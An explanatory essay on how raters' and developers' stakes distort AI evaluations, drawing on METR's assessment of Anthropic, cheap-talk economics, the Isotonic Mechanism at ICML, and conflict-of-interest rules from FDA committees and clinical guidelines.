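METR had more freedom to publish than in the spring, but readers still could not check most of its reasoning. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions also spare Anthropic scrutiny.

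Outside evaluations still depend partly on the judgement of the developer's staff. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain about this. Its evidence included its own tests, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR did the work unpaid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before it was published in November.

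### Rewriting the survey question

A developer could fix many of the problems in the Opus 4.6 survey at little cost. It could call the questionnaire "Survey on research work with the new model" and ask this:

> Think of the last ten tasks that an entry-level researcher on your team completed. Suppose five engineers spend the next three months building tools for this model. What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the model could then complete at least nine of those ten tasks, with no more supervision than the researcher had?

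This wording doesn't suggest an answer or mention safety levels. It also replaces "drop-in replacement" and "modest" improvements with things respondents can picture in the same way, which should reduce the misunderstandings Anthropic reported. Nine out of ten is an arbitrary standard, and the developer should set it before anyone tests the model. The developer could also ask a second question about the probability with today's tools.

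METR recommended either letting respondents give any percentage or adding an option such as "<1% chance". Suppose that 12 of 16 respondents answer 2 percent, two answer 30, one answers 45 and one answers 70. On the old form, 15 of the 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and under its approach Anthropic would have contacted only the person who answered 70. On the new form, the average is about 12 percent and four people see a substantial risk. The developer should publish all the answers, because neither the average nor the median of 2 percent would show that split.

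Answers should be anonymous to the employer. An outside organisation can collect them and remove details that would identify someone on a small team. It should ask everyone the same follow-up questions, such as what they took "complete" to mean and which task the model would be most likely to fail. If there are too many respondents to question them all, it can choose people at random from both those who gave high answers and those who gave low ones. The developer should publish the answers from before and after the follow-up, and count missing answers as missing.

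Anthropic included ordinary users among its respondents because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. However, people with little experience of a model may not know what it can do. METR wanted a larger sample, while Redwood Research cared more about hearing from people who understood the definitions and had thought about the subject. A developer can meet both aims by surveying widely, recording how many hours each person has used the model, and reporting experienced users' answers separately. People who built the model can answer too, but the developer should report their answers separately or apply its rules on recusal.

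Finally, the developer should ask outsiders the same question, such as university researchers or engineers who have left the company and sold their shares. They would need several weeks with the model and a set of real tasks, with confidential details removed, because they can't judge work they have never seen. If staff and outsiders agree, the employees' stake is less of a concern, although both groups could still be miscalibrated. If staff say 2 percent and outsiders say 30 percent, the developer should ask each group which tasks it expects the model to fail, and then have the model attempt them.

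## Choosing questions that a stake distorts less

Asking staff which tasks a model will fail is safer than asking for their overall opinion of it, because someone can run the tasks afterwards. An engineer can put a model's chance of qualifying at 2 percent, or a translator can give a text 40 out of 100, without penalty, and later events may never contradict them. Economists call such claims cheap talk and have worked out how much a listener can learn from them when the speaker has a stake.

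### What an unverifiable opinion can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who has to act on the sender's word. Applied to ratings, the rater knows an output's true quality, m, but the developer knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The rater sends a report, and the developer then gives the output a score, y. The developer's loss is (y − m)² and the rater's is (y − m − b)², so the rater wants every score to be b higher than the true quality.

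If the developer believed exact reports, the rater would report m + b. A developer who expected this would subtract b, the rater would then add more, and exact reports would soon mean nothing. A rough report can still be credible. The rater says only which interval the quality falls in, and the developer scores the output at the midpoint of that interval.

This works only if a rater whose output lies exactly on a boundary is equally happy with the report on either side. Her preferred score there is the boundary plus b, so it has to be halfway between the two midpoints. That condition simplifies to

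length of an interval = length of the interval below it + 4b

At a bias of 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below. Three intervals fit on the scale, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) calculated this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a program they wrote for such games. Four intervals don't fit, because the upper three alone would take up at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. At a bias of 1/4 or more, even two don't fit, and the rater can convey nothing. A small bias doesn't guarantee communication either, because there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores her, as Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes.

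A hundred-point scale therefore gets no more information from this rater than a choice of three intervals would. The three intervals are still useful, because they reduce the developer's mean squared error to about 0.016, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) without any report.

The intervals also differ in width. If a rater wants high scores, her lowest report is the most informative, because it covers only 0.13 of the scale while her highest covers 0.53. The pattern reverses for a translator who wants the machine to score badly, so her highest mark is the most informative.

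A coarse question gives a mildly biased rater fewer occasions to misreport. Suppose the developer asks only whether an output is in the better half, and scores a yes as 0.75 and a no as 0.25. A rater with a bias of 1/20 then misreports only when the quality is between 0.45 and 0.5, which is one output in twenty. On a fine scale, she has a reason to inflate her rating of every output. "Would you send this to a client?" is therefore a better question for her than "How good is this, from 0 to 100?"

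However, part of the loss in this model comes from the developer's suspicion. If the developer could commit to taking every report at face value, the rater would report exactly m + 0.05, and the mean squared error would be only 0.0025. Training a reward model comes close to such a commitment, because the algorithm fits the raters' choices without correcting them for bias. Second-guessing an expert with a small bias can therefore do more harm than the bias. This holds for a single rater. When a developer averages several raters' scores, each rater has a reason to exaggerate further to pull the average towards her preferred score, which is one argument for taking a median.

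The model also covers only deliberate misreporting. If a rater sincerely overrates every output by 0.05 and the developer knows this, the developer can subtract 0.05 to get the true value.

### Evidence that a rater can withhold but not fake

A rater has much less room to mislead if someone can check what she provides. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes it from cheap talk because people can withhold verifiable information but can't lie about it.

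Consider a company that has run ten standard tests on its translation system and can prove each pass with a certificate. A buyer who knows about the ten tests should treat every missing certificate as a failure. Suppose the buyer instead assumed that a company showing no certificates had passed about three tests. Companies that had passed four or more would gain by showing theirs, so the companies still showing none would be worse than the buyer had assumed. The buyer would then lower its estimate, and companies with three passes, then two, then one, would have a reason to show their certificates too. In the end, only a company with no passes would have nothing to gain by showing its results.

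Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker needs rival sources as well as scepticism. Competition between sources may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. The buyer in the example needs no source other than the company. But if the company also ran an eleventh test, on drug dosages, and the buyer has never heard of it, the buyer won't notice that a certificate is missing. A rival company that knows about the dosage test would bring it up.

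When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. In other settings, the decision maker needs both competition and scepticism. Sources can share an interest in leaving something out, even when there are many of them or they dislike each other. Ten translators who all fear machine translation will leave out the same things. Two rival AI companies will publicise each other's faults, but neither gains much by mentioning a fault that both their models share.

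A developer can ask raters for evidence that somebody else can check. A programmer who says that code is broken should supply an input on which it fails. A lawyer who says that advice is wrong should cite the statute or case that contradicts it. A translator who gives a low mark should identify the faulty sentence and correct it. Finding such a fault takes expertise, but a disinterested person with much less of it can often check the claim.

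A translator who reports only true errors may still look harder for them in the machine's work than in a colleague's. The remedy is to give the same two texts to someone with the opposite stake, such as a linguist employed by the company that sells the system, and count every error that passes the check, whoever reported it.

| Invented example: confirmed errors | Human translation | Machine translation |
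|---|---|---|
| Working translator reports | 2 | 8 |
| Seller's linguist reports | 6 | 3 |
| Reported by either | 6 | 8 |

The two raters together give the right comparison, though either alone would give a badly distorted one, and the developer doesn't have to estimate anyone's bias. It only has to check the errors and agree beforehand on what counts as a serious one, so that neither side can lengthen its list with trivial errors such as disputed commas.

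A rater can't prove that a text has no errors, but a determined search that finds none is good evidence. The developer has to know that the search was determined, and can test this by planting errors in the text. If the translator catches nine of ten errors planted in a machine translation and reports no others, few real errors of the same kind are likely to remain.

Some judgements don't come with checkable evidence. A novelist can quote a line she thinks is a cliché, and a reader can confirm that the line is there, but whether it spoils the story remains her opinion. For judgements like this, the developer has to rely on the form of the question.

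### What a comparison cancels

Raters differ in how generous they are, and many also favour or dislike a particular source. Write a rater's score for an output as

score = quality + leniency + preference for the source + noise

A rater's leniency affects their scores for two outputs equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. A pairwise comparison does this without any arithmetic. A preference for one source cancels only if both outputs come from the same source. In the invented label test, the working translators took 10 points off anything they believed a machine had written. If they compare a machine translation with a human one and recognise the machine's work, they will still favour the human one by 10 points. If they compare two versions of the machine's translation, the penalty applies to both and cancels, unless one version sounds more like a machine than the other.

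Raters who dislike AI, and the staff who built the model, are therefore well suited to comparing versions of that model, but not to comparing it with a person or a competitor.

Subtracting scores can add noise, since the difference between two equally noisy, independent scores has twice the variance of one score. A comparison also doesn't show how good either option is on its own, so a developer that needs to know whether a model is good enough has to add at least one absolute question or include something of known quality in the comparison.

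### Asking owners to rank their own work

Scientists know a great deal about their own papers and want all of them to score well. An author has an incentive to inflate the score when asked what one of her papers deserves, but when asked which of her papers is better, she cannot praise one without placing it above another. Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania used this idea in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021) to build a scoring method called the Isotonic Mechanism.

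An author with several submissions ranks them before she sees any reviews. The organiser then replaces the review scores y with the closest set of scores r that agrees with her ranking. In symbols, it chooses r to minimise

(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

subject to the condition that no paper gets a higher adjusted score than one she ranked above it.

Suppose papers 1 to 4 receive review scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and their author ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4 from best to worst. In her order, the scores are 8, 4, 7 and 3. The 4 and the 7 contradict her ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 5.5, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. If a new average clashes with a neighbouring score, the method averages over a larger group until no contradiction is left. The total, 22 here, never changes.

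Because the total is fixed, an author can do better by ranking her papers honestly. If reviewers made no errors, a true ranking would leave the scores unchanged and a false one would average some of them together. An author loses from averaging if high scores are disproportionately valuable to her. Suppose each paper is worth the square of its score to her, perhaps because a talk or a prize does far more for her than an ordinary acceptance. The scores 8, 7, 4 and 3 are then worth 138 to her, and the scores after a false ranking are worth 133.5.

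Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proved that a true ranking also maximises the author's expected payoff when reviews contain errors, under these conditions:

- She knows the true order of her papers.
- She gives her ranking before she sees the review scores.
- The reviewers' errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if the papers swap errors. Reviewers may be equally harsh on all her papers, but not harsher or more erratic on one than on another.
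- Her payoff is a sum over her papers, and what she gets from each paper is a convex function of its adjusted score. Each extra point is then worth at least as much as the point before.

The theorem still holds if an author cares more about a high score for a good paper than for a weak one. If she is unsure of the order, adding further wrong swaps to her ranking never makes her better off.

Su also showed that for honesty to be an owner's best strategy under every convex payoff, the question must consist of comparisons between the owner's items, which rules out any useful question about a single item. Some comparative questions fail too. If the organiser asks only whether the papers fall in one exact order, an author can sometimes gain by saying no when the answer is yes. Asking for a full ranking, the top tenth or the single best item does meet the standard.

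### When the payoff is a pass mark

The condition on payoffs is the easiest to break. Many authors mainly want their papers accepted, so a point that lifts a paper over the acceptance threshold is worth far more to them than a further point. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives a counterexample in which an author has papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, and a paper needs a score of at least 0 to be accepted. If she ranks them honestly, only the good paper is accepted. If she ranks the good paper last, the method averages all three scores to 0 and the conference accepts all three papers.

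Such tricks work less often than the example might suggest. In simulations with two papers and a pass mark of 6, *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) found that honesty gave better results for most combinations of true quality. Lying did better only when one paper was much better than the other, and even then it carried a serious risk that both would fail.

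Asking each author to nominate only one paper removes the need for her payoff to be convex. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) proved in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* that honesty is then her best strategy as long as a higher adjusted score never hurts her. They also found that at past conferences, the chance of winning an award rose ever more steeply with a paper's score, which fits the convexity condition, but the chance of acceptance levelled off near the top, which does not.

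### The experiment at ICML 2023

The theorem assumes that authors know which of their papers are better. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers surveyed authors just after the submission deadline and told them that their answers would not affect any decision. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

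To measure accuracy, the team picked one review score per paper at random, adjusted it to fit the rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. Adjustment lowered the mean squared error by 19 to 23 percent, depending on how the team handled papers with several authors. The true percentage improvement is probably larger, because the comparison scores contain noise that no adjustment could remove. But a conference that starts from the average of three or four reviews should expect a smaller gain, because that average has less noise to remove than a single score.

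Those other scores also come from reviewers, so the experiment shows that authors can help predict the scores a larger group of reviewers would give. It would not detect a prejudice that most reviewers share.

The rankings were modestly informative about scores. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale and their lowest-ranked papers averaged 4.50. For 42 percent of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the top-ranked one. Authors had partly anticipated this, estimating its probability at 37 percent on average.

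Only 59.4 percent said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted, so the accuracy of these rankings is a poor guide to the accuracy of rankings with consequences. Some of the others may just have been unsure, rather than planning to lie.

### Do authors know something that reviewers miss?

A follow-up study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), tracked 1,527 of the papers for 16 months and compared the rankings with citations, which don't come from the original reviewers. Papers that an author had ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as papers ranked last. The ratio was almost the same for accepted and rejected papers.

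Seventeen of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations were ranked first by at least one of their authors. This is less striking than it sounds because, with 797 authors and 1,527 papers, up to 52 percent of all the papers could have been someone's first choice even without ties. Five of the 22 were ranked last by at least one of their authors.

Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. The evidence is good among rejected papers. Those that authors ranked highest averaged 12.4 citations, and those they ranked lowest averaged 6.4. Sorting the same authors' papers by final review score gave averages of 10.0 for the highest-scored and 9.2 for the lowest.

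The evidence for self-ranking is weaker among accepted papers. The gap in average citations was 13.5 when the team sorted papers by self-ranking and 7.9 when it sorted them by final review score, but one paper with 979 citations strongly affects both figures. Its authors ranked it first among their papers, but reviewers scored it below the others. With 280 authors in the comparison, that paper adds at least 3 citations to an average. Without it, the gaps would be roughly 10 and 11, so the advantage of self-ranking would disappear. The upper quartiles also show no advantage for self-ranking, at 21 citations for the higher group and 15 for the lower under both sortings.

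As in Li's grant study, citations are a weak measure because researchers can cite whatever their own field is enthusiastic about. Authors may also promote their favourite papers more. The team allowed for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online, but some of the later citations may come from talks an author gave about the paper she prefers.

### Objections and replies

The journal that published the experiment invited other researchers to comment, and *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) answered them in May. Several commentators expected authors to behave differently once their rankings counted. A professor might rank a graduating student's paper too high to help the student find a job, or an author might favour the papers on which she is named first. The theorem assumes that an author cares about scores and not about who benefits from them. Others raised the pass-mark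 problem, or warned that authors would learn to exploit the system over several years, even if nobody did so in the first year.

Su and colleagues accept that these are real risks. They add that a strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, may still fail if authors don't understand why honesty is in their interest. Their main reply is that the incentive to misreport depends on how the ranking is used. If it only helps to decide which papers get another look, an author has less to gain from a false ranking than if it decides acceptance, and the effect is harder to predict. This is plausible, but it suggests only that cheating would be small, and authors might still gain by it.

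Another objection is that the method favours prolific authors, because a longer ranking removes more noise. In the 2023 data, the error fell from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who each had 17 papers, but only from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers. The team narrowed this difference by splitting long lists into blocks on related topics and adjusting each block separately. The errors were then 1.35 and 2.10, and the overall reduction in error was still about 21 percent. Authors with a single paper can't take part. They were about three quarters of all authors in 2023, but 77 percent of papers had at least one author who had submitted another.

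### How ICML used rankings in 2026

ICML gave the rankings a limited role in its 2026 reviews. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) explains that authors with several submissions could rank them after the deadline. The organisers adjusted the average review scores to fit these rankings, then sorted papers into a few categories by how much their scores changed. They showed each paper's category to the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers and recommend which to accept.

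An area chair who saw a large discrepancy could recruit another reviewer or reread the reviews. She couldn't see whether the adjustment had raised or lowered the score, so she didn't learn whether the authors thought well or badly of the paper. This makes it hard for an author to use the ranking to promote a paper. Seeing the discrepancies also helps chairs decide where to spend their limited time. The conference had 24,661 submissions and 1,728 area chairs, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), or about 14 papers per chair. ICML told area chairs to base their recommendations on the content of the reviews and not just on average scores, which further limits a ranking's influence.

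The *Rejoinder* describes a randomised experiment at the 2026 conference and promises findings later that year, but none appear to have been published by early December. Weijie Su invented the Isotonic Mechanism, helped to run the trials and oversaw its use as the conference's integrity chair. He is an expert with a stake in its success, so an outside team should repeat the analysis when the results come out.

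### Whether the theorem covers that use

The truthfulness theorem doesn't cover the 2026 policy, although Su and Su present it as the policy's foundation. The theorem applies to authors who benefit from higher adjusted scores, but under the policy an author gets nothing from the adjusted score itself. She cares whether the discrepancy is large enough to attract attention and whether that attention would help her.

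An author can then benefit from a false ranking. Imagine a conference that accepts papers with scores of about 6, and an author who expects an 8 for one paper and a 5.5 for another. If she ranks them honestly and the scores come out as expected, they match her ranking and neither paper is flagged. If she ranks the weaker paper first, the method moves both scores to 6.75, a change of 1.25 points each, and both papers may get a second look. The strong paper will probably still be accepted, and the weaker one was heading for rejection, so a second look can only help it. Because the policy hides the direction of the change, the area chair can't notice that the author ranked her papers oddly.

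The gain is small, which supports the argument for limited use. If the conference had accepted papers based on their adjusted scores, the same trick would have got both papers in outright. With the flag, the author gains only a chance that another reviewer likes the weaker paper, and the area chair loses some time.

Co-authorship also leaves a gap in the guarantee of honesty. When several authors rank the same paper, ICML averages the adjusted scores that result from their rankings. Su and colleagues found that this reduced error the most in 2023, but they note that averaging doesn't generally guarantee honest rankings. Two other ways of combining co-authors' rankings do guarantee honesty under certain conditions, and they reduced error only slightly less. The organisers therefore chose slightly more accuracy over a theoretical guarantee that no longer held anyway because of the flagging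 rule.

### Developers ranking their own model's outputs

An AI company has much the same stake in each of its model's outputs, just as an author does in each of her papers. Its staff could therefore rank a set of outputs while outside experts grade them, and the organiser could use the ranking to find grades that look wrong.

Because the total is fixed, no ranking can raise the model's average grade, so a company that cares only about the average gains nothing by lying. For the same reason, the ranking can't make the average more accurate. It helps only with questions about particular outputs, such as which grades need a second opinion or which answers belong in the training data.

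However, staff may not know the order. An engineer who built a tax assistant can't necessarily tell which of its answers about inheritance are right, so the company would need people who understand both the subject and the model. Graders' errors may not be exchangeable either, because experts are probably more erratic on a forty-page contract than on a short letter. Ranking outputs of a similar kind and length would help.

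Outputs are also much easier to produce than papers. Some commentators on the ICML experiment worried that authors would submit extra, low-effort papers to change how the ranking affected their other papers. A company could generate a thousand poor answers in minutes. The organiser should therefore choose the prompts, accept one answer to each and collect the ranking before anyone at the company sees a grade.

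The safest request is to name a single best output. A developer's staff could choose the best of four answers to the same prompt, or the best of several versions of a model. The result from Wen and colleagues would apply if the company benefits only from a higher adjusted grade for its choice. This wouldn't help to compare the model with a competitor's, because the staff would again be choosing between sources.

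Pass marks allow the same trick as the example with three papers. If a regulator required 90 percent of outputs to reach a certain grade, and used adjusted grades to decide, the company could rank its best outputs low so that the adjustment raised failing ones above the pass mark. Safety tests would give it an even stronger reason to lie, because one dangerous output can matter more than a hundred good ones. Suppose outside experts grade two answers 9 and 1 for safety. An honest ranking leaves those grades unchanged, but a false one turns both into 5, which makes the dangerous answer look mediocre. An organiser testing for safety should use the ranking only to decide which outputs need more graders, and should base the verdict on the unadjusted grades.

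## Deciding when to recuse, disclose or limit a rater's role

Careful wording can't remove every effect of a rater's stake. If one of the few people able to judge whether a product is safe enough to sell is a paid consultant to its maker, the organiser has to decide how much influence she should have on the verdict. Drug regulators and the panels that write clinical guidelines advising doctors on treatment have faced this decision for decades. They call such a stake a conflict of interest.

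### Four ways to handle a conflict

Disclosure is the mildest option. *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* (2026), a European guideline, relied mostly on disclosure. Panel members knew of one another's relevant interests when they spoke, and all of them kept the right to vote. Disclosure lets a panel use every member's knowledge, but it protects the verdict only if listeners know how much to discount what they hear.

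An organiser can also let conflicted experts advise without voting. The panel then keeps most of their knowledge but loses their judgement of how to weigh the evidence, and the experts can still slant their advice.

Recusal removes a member from particular items only. *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, a German guideline on throat cancer, provides a mild example. Its two coordinators had ties that affected two subsections, so they abstained on those and voted on the rest. Recusal can sacrifice expertise, because people often have ties in the areas they know best.

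Excluding conflicted raters from the whole panel is the easiest rule to enforce, but it wastes the most expertise. When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict (Lurie et al., 2006, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*).

### How advisers with company ties voted

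The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Lurie's team read the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. The team had its own stake, because it worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie. Committee members were recused in only 1 percent of their appearances.

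Seventy-six meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a product. Within the same meeting, voters with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as voters without one (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The ratio was 1.20 for ties to a competitor of the drug's maker. It was 0.74 for ties to the maker, but that figure comes from only 11 meetings, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.39 to 1.39.

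The result for competitors is odd, because someone paid by a rival company has a reason to want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may simply identify people who already think well of the industry.

Excluding the voters with conflicts of interest would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but much of that is simply the effect of counting fewer votes. A vote of 12 to 0 becomes 9 to 0 without three of the voters, even if those three had no bias.

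The result was more worrying in 2005, after the study period, when the committee reviewed three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Consultants to the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. The study separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds ratios below compare each group with members who had no ties. The last column converts them into percentages for a drug that 60 percent of members without ties would support.

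| Tie | Odds ratio | Share voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Maker only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 | 88% |

The evidence that an exclusive tie matters more is weaker than it looks, although the idea makes sense, since a consultant to five companies has little to gain from the success of one. The ratio of 1.49 was statistically significant and the ratio of 1.16 was not, but the difference between them is only about 0.9 times its standard error, judging by the published p-values. The advisory board figure is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 15. Even the bottom of that range is a good reason to ask raters what they do for a company as well as what it pays them.

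*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the available studies. Across 17,816 individual votes on FDA committees, members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (interval 1.07 to 1.21). Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device (0.93 to 1.69), based on only 86 guidelines. For opinion pieces such as editorials, the ratio was 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55). The last two intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that opinion pieces leave more room for interpretation, which would also be a reason to give raters specific questions.

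### Did the tie change the vote?

None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies they reviewed had not adequately accounted for other differences between the documents. For example, experts on a promising new cancer drug may be more likely both to work with companies and to have good reason to recommend it.

Comparing members of the same committee solves that problem, because they all vote on the same drug. Another problem remains because companies choose their consultants. Suppose 60 out of 100 specialists like a drug, and its maker hires ten consultants, nine of whom already like it. If the payments change nobody's mind, 90 percent of the consultants will vote for the drug, compared with 51 of the other 90 specialists, or 57 percent. The company's choice of consultants would alone produce a gap almost as large as the one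 at the COX-2 meeting.

An organiser may still want to limit the consultants' role, because a panel full of people a company picked for their enthusiasm is unrepresentative whether or not the money affected them. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since asking consultants to give up their contracts a year in advance should help if payments change votes, but won't if companies merely hire people who already support them.

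To find out which is happening, a researcher would have to follow the same experts before and after they acquire a tie, or compare their votes on products the tie affects with their votes on products it doesn't. A company that collects AI ratings can make the second comparison more easily than a drug regulator can, and the test of tax advisers is an example.

### Advice without a vote

Li's finding that reviewers close to a grant application judge its quality better is a reason not to exclude conflicted experts altogether. In 2010, Gordon Guyatt and other leaders of the American College of Chest Physicians' guideline on preventing blood clots proposed a way to keep using such experts' knowledge. Science Codex reported that their plan gave intellectual conflicts the same emphasis as financial ones and made a specialist in research methods without important conflicts responsible for each chapter.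 Conflicted experts could help gather and interpret the evidence, but only members without important conflicts would decide on the recommendation.

Guyatt later chaired the steering committee of Canada's 2017 guideline on opioids for chronic pain, which used a similar division. Thirteen pain specialists, ranging from supporters of opioids to extreme sceptics, helped choose the topics and gave advice where research was lacking. A separate panel of 13 clinicians and two patients voted without the specialists in the room, and a recommendation needed the support of 80 percent of the panel.

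The screening still missed one of the 15 voters, who had taken industry money for educational talks. He had declared this before the vote, but a single project coordinator handled the forms, and the declaration never reached the steering committee, which discovered the conflict only after finishing the guideline. CIHR, Canada's federal funder of health research, investigated and concluded that the conflict had not affected the recommendations.

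CIHR had helped pay for the guideline it was investigating, so it was not disinterested, although it asked experts at the US National Institutes of Health to compare the guideline with an American one. The voting rule is better evidence for CIHR's conclusion. A recommendation needed 80 percent of the vote, or 12 of 15 votes, so one supporter could change the result only if exactly 11 others agreed with him. No panel member asked to record a dissent, and most of the recommendations aimed to reduce the harm from opioids. He could still have influenced the discussion, which a vote count doesn't measure.

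Advice is the weak point of this arrangement. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that conflicts affect members' votes. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, among whom those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. These speakers are not typical experts, since companies often pay for supporters to attend, but a committee whose voters have no conflicts can still hear a very one-sided account.

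Organisations also break their own rules. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 41 organisations reported requiring most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, but 25 of them had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to companies.

### Can a rule cover intellectual commitment?

Financial interests leave records, but a commitment to a theory is harder to define. Almost every expert has opinions about their subject, so a rule against strong opinions could leave nobody worth asking. The subtitle of *Conflicts of Interest Ethics* (2012), a paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, describes conflict rules as "Silencing Expertise". Nejstgaard and colleagues also think it is a problem to call beliefs and schools of thought conflicts of interest, because no researcher is free of them.

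The evidence that such commitments distort recommendations is limited. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study can't separate the effect of belief from that of income.

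One option is to define a rater's commitment by something anyone can check. The rules for *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* barred members from voting if they had written a paper that served as evidence for the guideline. This rule is easy to apply, and it covers people whose reputations depend on how the panel reads their work. But it also bars a careful sceptic who ran the best trial, and it allows a committed advocate to vote if they have never published anything.

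A narrow rule like this seems right for recusal, because excluding people for their convictions requires someone to judge those convictions. For commitments the rule doesn't cover, the organiser can seek a balance of views, as the Canadian team did with its pain specialists. In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to writing the evidence is writing the model answer or the rubric, so someone who wrote either should not decide a dispute about whether it is correct.

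### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can do harm. In the experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses exaggerated more when the guessers knew about that incentive, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough.

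Disclosure can leave someone worse off even though it makes them more suspicious. In an invented example, a jar holds $15. An adviser with an undisclosed interest says it holds $19, and the guesser takes off $2 out of ordinary caution and guesses $17. After the interest is disclosed, the adviser says $23, and the guesser takes off $4 and guesses $19.

Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may exaggerate more after giving a warning because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel the warning gives them moral permission to mislead. They tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and found that showing people unbiased advice next to the biased advice partly remedied the problem.

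In some later experiments, however, feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm, as Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying on purpose, and that such experiments are unrealistic. Cain is defending his own finding, but the criticism is reasonable because a doctor who sincerely overrates a drug shows no sign of lying. The coin experiments are artificial too, because the advisers were strangers with little to lose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

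In AI training, ratings from interested parties will almost certainly be discounted too little, because the data used to train a standard reward model doesn't include raters' declared interests, such as shares they own. Disclosure therefore helps only if someone uses it to decide which items a rater is given or how much her ratings count. It is probably safest for raters to declare their interests privately to whoever assigns the work, before they see any items. They would then have less reason to exaggerate, because they wouldn't expect a reader to discount their scores.

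### A rule for collecting ratings

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a framework that covers money, professional status, intellectual interests and personal relationships, as well as the interests of a person's institution. An organiser could turn those categories into a short form:

- Which AI developers, or companies whose products the outputs may discuss, have paid you or your close family in the past 12 months? What did you do for them, and do you own shares in any of them?
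- Did you help to build any system in this evaluation, or write its training data, model answers or rubrics?
- Do you sell a service that the system could replace?
- Have you published or campaigned on the questions you will be rating?
- Do you represent an organisation, and who funds it?

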